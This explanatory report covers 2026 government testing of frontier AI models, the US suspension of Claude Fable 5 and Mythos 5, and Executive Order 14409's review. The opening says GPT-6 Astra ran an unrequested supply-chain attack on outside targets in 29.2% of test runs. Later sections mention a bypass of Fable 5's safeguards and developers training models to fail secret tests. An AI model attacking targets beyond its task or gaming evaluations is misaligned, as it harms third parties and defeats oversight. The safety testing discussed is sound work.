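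UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in September and published some of its findings, which The Next Web reported on 28 September. The testers switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests, and ran the model in a simulation. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, in which an intruder tampers with software that the targets rely on. Nobody had asked it to do this, and the targets were outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did the same in 6.3% of runs.

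The test does not show how often the public version would behave like this, because that version has its filters on. Astra may also have recognised the simulation as a test. The comparison between the two models is still informative, and it concerns the same sort of fault that reportedly led OpenAI to shelve Astra's successor.

The result appeared 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra, too late for the first customers to take it into account. But this timing also has an advantage for the testers, because OpenAI had time to respond to the findings before release and the public could read some of them afterwards.

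UK AISI also has to answer questions from Parliament. In September its director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Liam Byrne, the MP who leads the Commons committee on business and trade, and acknowledged that the institute had not received Anthropic's newest model. A committee can ask follow-up questions and criticise the institute publicly, which makes it a forum in Bovens's sense. Members of the US Congress have sent CAISI's superiors similar questions, but the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI in November.

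### Who tests first

UK AISI had not received Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched on 1 September for a limited set of American organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. De Zoete told Byrne that nobody outside the United States had access to the model. British officials told the *Financial Times* that they saw the restriction as part of a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

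Later that month Politico reported another explanation. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out" (quoted in Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*).

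A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The British government's public statement neither confirmed nor denied the report, and said that UK AISI continued to work closely with the US government, OpenAI and Anthropic.

It is unclear whether the request was the reason UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1. Anthropic may have been following the request, or it may have made a commercial choice to serve only American customers at first. The institute did get Astra before its release in the same week. That is compatible with the official's account if the Americans had finished with Astra in time, so the policy may have been to give Britain access after the Americans rather than to exclude it.

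The government that tests a model second may have too little time. If a developer sets aside 30 days for government testing and the US uses 25 of them, the UK has five left. That may be enough to run its standard tests but not to investigate any strange results.

The American position has some merit. A second testing team adds to the risk of a leak, and a government reasonably wants to repair its own systems before more people can use a powerful hacking tool. But Anthropic was already offering Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations, and a British government laboratory seems no more likely to lose control of it than they were. The White House may have worried more about what a foreign government, even an allied one, would do with the model.

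Excluding a second tester can also let more dangerous models through. The reviewers in the worked example caught 70% of dangerous models. Adding a second team that is equally good and makes its mistakes independently would raise this to 91%, because both teams would miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). Of the 50 dangerous models, 4 or 5 would get past both teams, compared with 15 for one team. False alarms about safe models would rise from 95 to roughly 180, but a false alarm harms a developer less when the testers cannot block anything. The benefit shrinks if both teams use the same tests.

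On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that Washington had reversed its position and would again let American developers give UK AISI early access. Citing *The Telegraph*, LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the change to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment when Reuters asked them, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). British access therefore changed twice within a few weeks, and the US government did not publish either decision or the reasons for it.

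### What secrecy buys

Defenders of confidential testing usually argue that it makes developers more candid. They say a company will show testers a version of its model with reduced safeguards, and admit what went wrong in its own tests, only if it trusts them not to tell competitors or the press. This is plausible, since testers who cannot compel developers to take part have to keep them willing to come back. Forty private evaluations may well do more for safety than four public ones.

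But voluntary testing doesn't have to be entirely private. OpenAI gave UK AISI access to Astra even though the institute publishes findings about the models it tests. The US government seems to have wanted CAISI to stop publishing reports, but there is little sign that developers did. A week before news of the order broke, OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI. It may have done so because one federal tester is easier to deal with than different rules in each state, but it evidently did not regard CAISI as a threat.

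Secrecy also makes it harder to see what government testing is for. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group that works on technology, told the Associated Press that the government's role is unclear when the largest companies are also setting up their own evaluation systems and hiring outside evaluators. One reason for government testing is that a government could insist on access, whereas a company can limit an outside evaluator's access or stop working with it, but neither government currently insists. A better reason is that officials know things about weapons and foreign hackers that private evaluators don't, though this supports keeping the tests secret more than it supports keeping the results secret.

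The Associated Press compared CAISI with the US agency that crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. CAISI could not simply publish its results in the same way, because a description of how to get a model to attack a bank is much more useful to a criminal than a crash test result. But after each model's release, it could publish a short notice stating which risks it tested for, how many days it had and whether the developer dealt with any serious problem. If a developer objected to such a notice, outsiders would have reason to wonder what the test had found.

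Such notices would be easy to cancel because CAISI has no permanent legal standing. Lawmakers had drafted bills to give it that standing, but Congress had passed none of them by May. The White House could therefore replace CAISI's director, stop its reports and move part of its work to other agencies without new legislation. In June, the White House used CAISI again to help clear Anthropic's Fable 5 for release.

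UK AISI is better funded and more open than its US counterpart, but it is also part of a government department and has no statute of its own, so a future minister could silence it just as quickly. Even a minister who supports the institute cannot guarantee it access to models that American companies own. Legislation in either country could protect the testers from sudden changes of policy, but it would help the public only if it also required them to publish their findings, since a permanent institution could still keep them secret.

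## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

CAISI cannot block a model's release, but the Commerce Department, which it is part of, can halt access to a model after release. On 12 June 2026 the department applied export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad, to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched three days earlier. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), this was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

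### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had filters that blocked requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted members of Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and none of them found a method that unlocked a broad range of hacking abilities.

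Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government the launch date several times and nobody objected. A person close to Anthropic also told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment, in a story carried by the Miami Herald as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). If that is right, the government approved the model and then acted against it within the week, but the claim comes only from Anthropic's side.

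Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another matter. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. He added that the hacking abilities of all the leading models worried him, not only Anthropic's. This account comes from *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), which draws on more than half a dozen people involved. Politico's source said instead that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model. According to Axios, at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening or Friday morning.

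According to Axios' source at Anthropic, the government phoned the company at about 1 pm on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". Anthropic left them up. At 5:21 pm it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. Both models were offline by about 10 pm.

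The order covered foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff, but not Americans. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Many people reach a model through another company's software, so Anthropic would have had to identify the person behind each request, not just its own customers.

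### Eighteen days or nineteen

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, later met Lutnick. Amodei kept a low profile, which helped reduce friction, according to sources cited in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Lutnick then relaxed the order in two steps.

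| Date | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | What Lutnick reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for every foreign national | The same | Criminal and civil penalties |
| 26 June | No licence needed for listed organisations and their foreign employees, or for Anthropic's foreign employees | No change | The right to change the list at any time |
| 30 June | Controls lifted | Controls lifted | The right to reimpose the controls |

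The list of 26 June covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

The controls lasted from 12 to 30 June, or 18 days, the figure in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*. Customers could use Fable 5 again after 19 days, and organisations on the approved list could get Mythos 5 back after about two weeks. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access to Mythos 5 for its other Glasswing partners, so officials kept some influence over who used it.

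Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to three things, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*:

- to look for security risks proactively and deal with them;
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- to report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick can reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change. None of the three commitments, as reported, includes a test that a model must pass, so he has a lot of room to decide whether Anthropic has kept them. The second commitment also covers models that did not exist when he issued the order. In its announcement, Anthropic promised designated officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and staff and computing power for government testing.

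### Two accounts of one Friday

David Sacks, a technology adviser to the president, gave the administration's account the day after the shutdown. He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the safeguards, that officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the administration reluctantly issued the order after he refused. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" and said it had dismissed the request. An official also claimed that Anthropic had described Amodei as unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to the company denied that there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

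Anthropic said it had never refused to fix anything. It said Lutnick's letter contained no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and considered the weakness narrow. It also said the software flaws Fable 5 had found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too.

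Much of the two sides' accounts is compatible. Officials wanted Fable 5 taken down, Amodei argued that the weakness was narrow, and Anthropic kept the model available until it received the order. The two sides mainly disagree about how much warning and explanation the company had. Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic* summarises a Politico article in which officials described a 24-hour effort to persuade the company. Anthropic's side dates the first call to four hours before the letter. A list of calls with their times would settle most of this disagreement.

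Both sides can be criticized. Anthropic knew more than its complaint about the letter might suggest, because Amazon had already told it about the weakness, but it still had to guess whether this was what worried the government. The government's 90-minute deadline left very little time to investigate a security report, and officials have not explained publicly why they could not wait until Monday.

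### How bad was the weakness?

Anthropic later tested other models and reported that many less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found according to Amazon's report. Anthropic is not an ideal source for this because it was defending its own product. But Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the report because Anthropic shared it with her, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents.

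On 14 June a group of security specialists led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, published an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. They wanted the order lifted and such risks assessed in future through an "open, scientific and transparent process", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*. The letter began with 54 signatures and had more than 100 by 16 June. The signatories thought that models of this class were good at finding and exploiting flaws, but that similar abilities were available elsewhere.

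The signatories know the subject, though some had an interest in the outcome. Security leaders at Nvidia signed, for example, and Nvidia was one of about 200 organisations with access to Mythos through Glasswing. That interest is also part of their argument, because the order took a tool away from people who defend networks.

Anthropic objected more broadly that nobody could launch a model if one narrow weakness were enough to recall it, because no developer can yet make safeguards that are impossible to bypass. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 people independently test a model and each has a 2% chance of finding a narrow way past its safeguards. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^200, or 98%. If better safeguards cut each tester's chance to 0.2%, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 33%. Fable 5 had far more than 200 users. A workable recall rule has to depend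 on how much damage a weakness allows.

Anthropic has since proposed such a rule, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The rule would score a weakness on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then takes and how easy the technique is to discover. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first of these. Developers should not be alone in setting the scale for judging their own models, but the government had not published one.

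### What the National Security Agency wanted

The weakness may not have been the main reason for the order. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects government systems, was urging emergency export controls on Anthropic's technology before Fable 5 came out. Herrera and Nolan cite *The Washington Post* for this.

The *Post* traced the alarm partly to Glasswing. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that were to receive the earlier Mythos model, and the administration approved it. Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The NSA may also have had direct experience of the model.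 TechSpot's *Anthropic Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems* reports a second-hand claim from Senator Mark Warner, who said the agency's head told him that Mythos broke into almost all of its classified systems within hours during an authorised exercise.

Concern about who had access would help explain two of Lutnick's decisions that otherwise seem odd. Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, but Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, which never had all of those safeguards and was available only to selected partners. He then lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5 first, although it was the more dangerous version, for organisations on a government-approved list. If officials cared mostly about who was using the model, Amazon's warning prompted the order but was not the main reason for it.

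Politics could also explain the order. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied any connection. Dean Ball, who worked briefly on AI policy in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic in particular or came from extreme caution about national security. Outsiders cannot tell either, because the government has not published the evidence it relied on.

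### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick cited two legal powers. A 2018 law lets the department put interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A regulation lets it demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, accepts that the reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about that risk, but finds no precedent for using the regulation against every foreign person.

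A more basic problem is that Anthropic may not have been exporting anything. A user in Canada sends Fable 5 a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on a server. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think it lacks that power now.

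The order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Under the rules, an American company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner there is treated as having exported it to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the department might argue that answering questions amounts to a release. A rival could ask a model a great many questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation, and so obtain much of the technology without seeing the weights. But the rules exclude a similar case. Giving a foreigner a finished program does not count as this kind of export, even though an engineer can sometimes work backwards from the program to its source code.

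Lawyers disagree about how serious these problems are. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground". Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, called it "facially plausible" and thought export controls could work as a licensing system. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down the order. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which left the court little time to rule.

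### What the government never published

The public learned about the order from Anthropic, from leaks, and from officials' anonymous briefings and social media posts. Bloomberg obtained the first letter and published it on 16 June, and journalists saw the later letters that relaxed and lifted the controls. The government did not publish its evidence for the order, the standard it applied or its legal reasoning. The letter of 12 June named foreign military intelligence as the danger, but Lutnick did not explain how Fable 5 or Mythos 5 would help such a service or why the danger required a worldwide ban.

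Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked for most of this on 18 June. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026) contains their twelve questions. They asked which technical tests supported the order, who ran them, whether the department had judged other companies' models by the same standard, and when it first told Anthropic of its concerns. They also asked what would persuade the department to lift the controls and who would decide. They offered to hear secret material in a classified meeting and requested an answer by 26 June. The department does not appear to have published an answer.

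According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the safeguards that Fable 5 had at launch and the improved ones, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI has not released the results, and has reportedly been told to stop publishing its evaluations. If Anthropic's account is correct, the department's own specialists thought well of safeguards that other officials had considered inadequate. It would be useful to know whether anyone asked for CAISI's view before Lutnick signed the letter.

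In Bovens's terms, Anthropic faced a forum that could impose severe consequences, which the voluntary tests lacked. But that forum answered to hardly anyone while the order was in force. Members of Congress could ask questions without getting a public reply, and the lawsuit had barely started. Anthropic said it supports giving the government power to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The order did not meet this reasonable standard.

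### Customers, developers and people who find weaknesses

An order to suspend a model after release, unlike a review that delays its launch, takes away something customers have already built into their work. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 before it went offline. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every internal tool that relied on the two models, check the nationality of the people using them and prepare for controls on other models. The disruption also had a lasting effect on users. In more than 99% of cases, Anthropic's new filter blocks the technique Amazon reported, but it also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

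The order worked quickly because Anthropic hosts its models. Structured access gives a developer control over its models wherever they are used, and the developer's government can use that control too. Some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch" and wanted Europe to have its own AI. If customers abroad respond by choosing models they can download, a similar order could not cut off their access, but the models could not be recalled either.

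Other developers had to work out the rule from a single case. One person familiar with the matter described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime". An official said any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration first. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request. Johnson's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* quotes a post by Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, criticising "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". A developer that does not know the standard has good reason to seek informal approval, but Anthropic says it had done so and that this did not help.

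The order may also make people less willing to report weaknesses. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government about their models. A company that finds a flaw in its own model now has to consider that telling officials could get the model taken off the market. Anthropic has promised to notify the government of significant weaknesses anyway, and it has opened a programme for outside researchers to report them. Keeping that promise will harm its business if a narrow weakness can bring back the controls.

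A company that finds a flaw in a rival's model has the opposite incentive. Amazon makes AI models that compete with Claude, but it has also invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud business. It stood to lose money from the shutdown as well as gain from it, and there is no sign that Jassy intended to cause it. The other companies that called officials have not been publicly identified, so outsiders cannot judge what they stood to gain. Officials should still listen to competitors, who have the skill and motive to look hard for faults. But someone independent should check their reports before officials act, and the developer needs time to respond. Security researchers commonly give a software company weeks or months to repair a flaw before they publish it.

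## The US pre-release review under Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary government review of powerful models. The order is public, but officials did not publish the framework for carrying it out, which they finished by 1 August. Most of what outsiders know about the review therefore comes from leaks and from how officials treated two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

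An earlier draft of the order proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. The White House scrapped that draft in May, and Trump signed a milder version without a ceremony after weeks of internal conflict, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*.

### What the order provides

Most of the order is about protecting computer systems from attacks that AI makes easier, but Section 3 creates the review. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the government's cybersecurity agency) 60 days to produce a set of tests and a framework.

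Clause (a) requires the agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process to measure how good models are at cyber operations, and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Because the clause mentions only cyber capabilities, it would apparently not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

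Under the framework in clause (b), developers can ask whether a model they are building is covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. They can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early to help protect critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", who get it before the public. People often describe the period as the last month before release, as De Mooy did, but the order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does. If the government took all 30 days and the partners then had the model to themselves for two weeks, everyone else would wait 44 days.

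Clause (c) prevents anyone from reading section 3 as authority for a mandatory licence or permit, but it does not ban licensing altogether. Officials cannot use section 3 to block a model, though they can use another law, and section 5(a) preserves agencies' existing powers. Lutnick did not contradict the order when he halted Fable 5, because he relied on export control law, but a developer who had read clause (c) could reasonably feel misled.

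Section 5(c) gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court. Executive orders routinely contain such a clause, but it matters more here because developers hand over valuable models. If officials keep a model for 60 days, or accept a rival's partners and reject the developer's, the developer cannot sue them for breaking the order and would have to show that they broke some other law. In Bovens's terms, the order creates no forum to which the officials must answer, although the developer has one.

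### GPT-5.6 and its twenty partners

The government reviewed GPT-5.6 while officials were still writing the framework. In late June, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to launch the model only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* relied on one source for its account of the request, and called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The source said officials had acted because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and were doing the same with all models of that calibre.

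Altman discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Section 3 gives nobody the power to approve a model, but Lutnick seems to have understood the review as an approval process.

OpenAI could legally have refused, but doing so would have been a considerable risk because Lutnick had shut down a competitor's models less than two weeks earlier. Fear was probably not the only reason OpenAI agreed, since Axios' source said the company had begun working with officials on the release before the Fable 5 directive.

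The limited preview began on 26 June with about 20 partners. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* reports that the government individually approved the partners, but also describes them as organisations whose identities OpenAI had shared with the government. The article does not make clear who chose them. OpenAI may have chosen its own customers and only shared their names, leaving officials able to object. Or officials may have controlled who could buy an American company's product, without published criteria or any way for a rejected customer to appeal.

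CAISI then tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. The Commerce Department cleared a wider release, which took place on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. It is unclear what CAISI found in the extra testing or whether OpenAI changed the model as a result.

Section 3 of the order puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge and gives the Commerce Department and the White House offices a consulting role. With GPT-5.6, however, two White House offices made the request, and the Commerce Department tested the model and cleared it. A developer who had followed the order's text would have gone to the wrong officials. The mismatch may be due to an unfinished framework, and the NSA may have been involved without public disclosure.

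OpenAI cooperated, but Altman told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to The Information, and the company later said such a process should not become the long-term default. Google also took part, and said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

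### Astra

GPT-6 Astra was a harder case because OpenAI had classified the model as Critical in cybersecurity. In an interview for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra, and he called the review a "productive process". He said it was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it." OpenAI began releasing the model the next day.

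Altman gave the interview at a meeting of G20 ministers, where he also appeared on stage with Lutnick. He had good reason to be polite about the review, so his praise is weaker evidence than his cooperation. "Productive" could also mean that officials found a serious flaw, found nothing, or worked quickly. He also said that working closely with safety institutes in the US, the UK and elsewhere would become more important as models improve.

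The public does not know how long the US review took, what it found, or whether the NSA's director designated Astra a covered frontier model. OpenAI's Critical level and the NSA's threshold are separate standards, so a model could meet one without meeting the other, though it would be surprising if the NSA considered Astra unremarkable. UK AISI, by contrast, published some results from its own tests of Astra.

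### The framework behind closed doors

On Monday 3 August, a White House official announced that the framework was complete. The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that the tests and the threshold are classified but the framework itself is not. The framework is being kept private anyway. The official said that something being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

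This is a weak reason for withholding the framework. Officials don't publish every unclassified email either, but companies need a framework that tells them how to get a model reviewed. According to TechRadar, the White House has also argued that there are legitimate reasons to keep parts of the evaluation secret. That argument is better, but it supports removing those parts and publishing the rest.

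OpenAI, Anthropic and Google submitted edits to a draft in late July, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). On the morning of 4 August, Semafor reported that the same companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both reports can be right if the companies had seen a draft but not the final version.

Officials presented the framework that day at a meeting with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and some smaller companies. One of Fortune's sources said that only a handful of companies were in the room when the framework came up, which may be why other reports say smaller and open-source developers were generally left out. Fortune reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but nobody has published what they agreed to.

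Most of the known details come from people whom officials had briefed, and who spoke to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and other outlets.

| | Public text of the order | Reported contents of the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those above a secret threshold for cyber capabilities | Closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, with neither term clearly defined |
| Who reviews | The NSA's director makes the designation | Officials from several agencies |
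| When | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | The same period, with a version as close to release as possible |
| Security | Rules on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
| Trusted partners | Developer and government choose them together | Unclear, including whether foreign governments qualify |

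The framework leaves out open models and reportedly states that nothing in it restricts them after release. The review therefore does not cover the releases where a mistake cannot be reversed.

One reason for the exclusion is that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the Chinese developers whose open models worry Washington most, would be unlikely to volunteer their models to the NSA. The exclusion also spares American open-source developers a month's delay. But an American company that wanted a review before releasing the weights of a very capable hacking model would apparently have no settled way to get one. Some companies that work with open weights told Fortune they were unsure whether they could submit a model, and some feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved".

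Asking for a nearly finished model lets reviewers test what customers will get, whereas an early version may behave differently. But by then the developer has usually planned a launch, so a serious finding is harder to act on. Testing an early version and then checking the final one would avoid much of this problem.

Fortune took the framework's limit on employees' access to mean that a company's own staff would have to restrict their use of the model during the review. If so, this could be the framework's most useful rule, because it would cover the internal use of unreleased models, which most reviews ignore and which led to the Hugging Face attack. But it could also stop staff from fixing the problems reviewers find. Without the framework's text, outsiders cannot tell which employees the rule covers or whether it makes an exception for such fixes.

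### Secret tests and unknown standards

The NSA has two good reasons to keep its tests secret. First, a developer that knew the exact tasks could train its model to fail them while leaving its other hacking skills intact, since a low score spares the developer a delay of up to a month. Second, the tests could guide attackers. A list of simulated attacks on power stations, for example, would reveal which weaknesses the government worries about and, by omission, which it has not thought of. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026) presents this as the strongest argument available to the administration, but argues that officials could publish who conducts the review, and on what timetable, without revealing any test.

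In June, the former Trump adviser Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the supposedly voluntary programme was a licensing system, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. He predicted that the administration would refuse every request for a general release until it had a standard. Ball was about to join OpenAI, which was waiting for a decision on the general release of GPT-5.6, though he had made similar arguments before.

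His prediction was wrong. The government cleared GPT-5.6 within about two weeks, restored Fable 5 and let Astra go ahead in September. But officials can approve a model without a standard as easily as they can block one, and the next developer can't work out from three favourable decisions what it has to do.

Ball's objection and the case for secrecy mostly concern different things. The NSA's classified tests determine whether a model is dangerous enough to need a review. Ball wanted to know which safeguards would satisfy officials once a model is in the review. The order does not address this, because the review is voluntary and officially has nothing to pass. Publishing the tests would not have answered his question, and officials could publish a list of the safeguards they expect without helping anyone cheat on the tests.

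Officials could describe the threshold without revealing the tests. OpenAI has published descriptions of its High and Critical levels, but not all of the tests behind them. The NSA might give up a little secrecy by publishing a similar paragraph. Adversaries would learn roughly what the agency considers dangerous, but they could guess most of that from OpenAI's descriptions.

Ball also thought that developers need real customers to improve their safeguards, because they cannot foresee every problem. This is a reasonable argument for releasing models in stages, but it is less persuasive for a model that can attack critical systems, since other people would be harmed while developers learned. Early access for trusted partners is a sensible compromise if the partners are varied enough to run into the problems that ordinary users would.

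### A collection worth stealing

A government that reviews every leading closed model gathers a great deal of information in one place. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an explanation of the order by Congress's research staff, warned that sensitive model details and cyber threat data concentrated in federal systems could become a target. It also said reviewers were likely to ask developers probing questions about their models' design, their training data and the results of attempts to make the models misbehave.

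If one agency keeps notes on three developers, a spy may be able to get all their secrets by breaking into that agency instead of three companies. The notes might also be more useful than the models, because a test report can describe an attack that worked. The order also creates a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which collects newly discovered software flaws so that people can repair them. A thief who stole this information could use the flaws directly until they were repaired.

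How serious this risk is depends on details that are not public. If reviewers test a model on the developer's own servers, the government never holds the weights, and a thief could steal only the reports from the government. The leaks' phrase "high-security environments" could mean the government's computers or the developer's. If Senator Warner's second-hand claim about Mythos and the NSA's classified systems is true, even the NSA would have trouble protecting the collection from an attacker with a similar model.

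The Congressional Research Service also noted that a voluntary review does not cover models whose developers decline to take part, and that 30 days may be too short to find some risks. It added that the order relies on existing budgets, so it is unclear how agencies will pay for the new work.

### What a month costs

Ball argued that developers recover much of a model's enormous cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and prices fall. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the leading model on this index kept its lead for a median of about seven weeks. A 30-day hold would take up about 60% of that time. If trusted partners then had exclusive access for 13 days, as with GPT-5.6, the total would rise to about 88%.

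These figures assume that the government delays one developer's release but not its rivals' releases. Suppose developer A has a leading model ready today, and a rival will have a better one ready in 49 days.

| How long A leads | Rival's model held for 30 days | Rival's model not held |
|---|---|---|
| A's model held for 30 days | 49 days | 19 days |
| A's model not held | 79 days | 49 days |

If both developers go through the review, A keeps its full 49-day lead, but the lead starts a month later, so users wait longer and A receives its revenue later. The review hurts a developer mainly when others skip it, so a voluntary review puts the careful developer at a disadvantage. Whatever the rival does, A gains 30 days of lead by staying out. Government pressure may be the only thing that keeps developers from doing so.

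The review excludes open models. If they trail closed models by about 4.4 months, as Mozilla estimated, and closed models wait 30 days before release, the gap that customers see shrinks to about 3.4 months.

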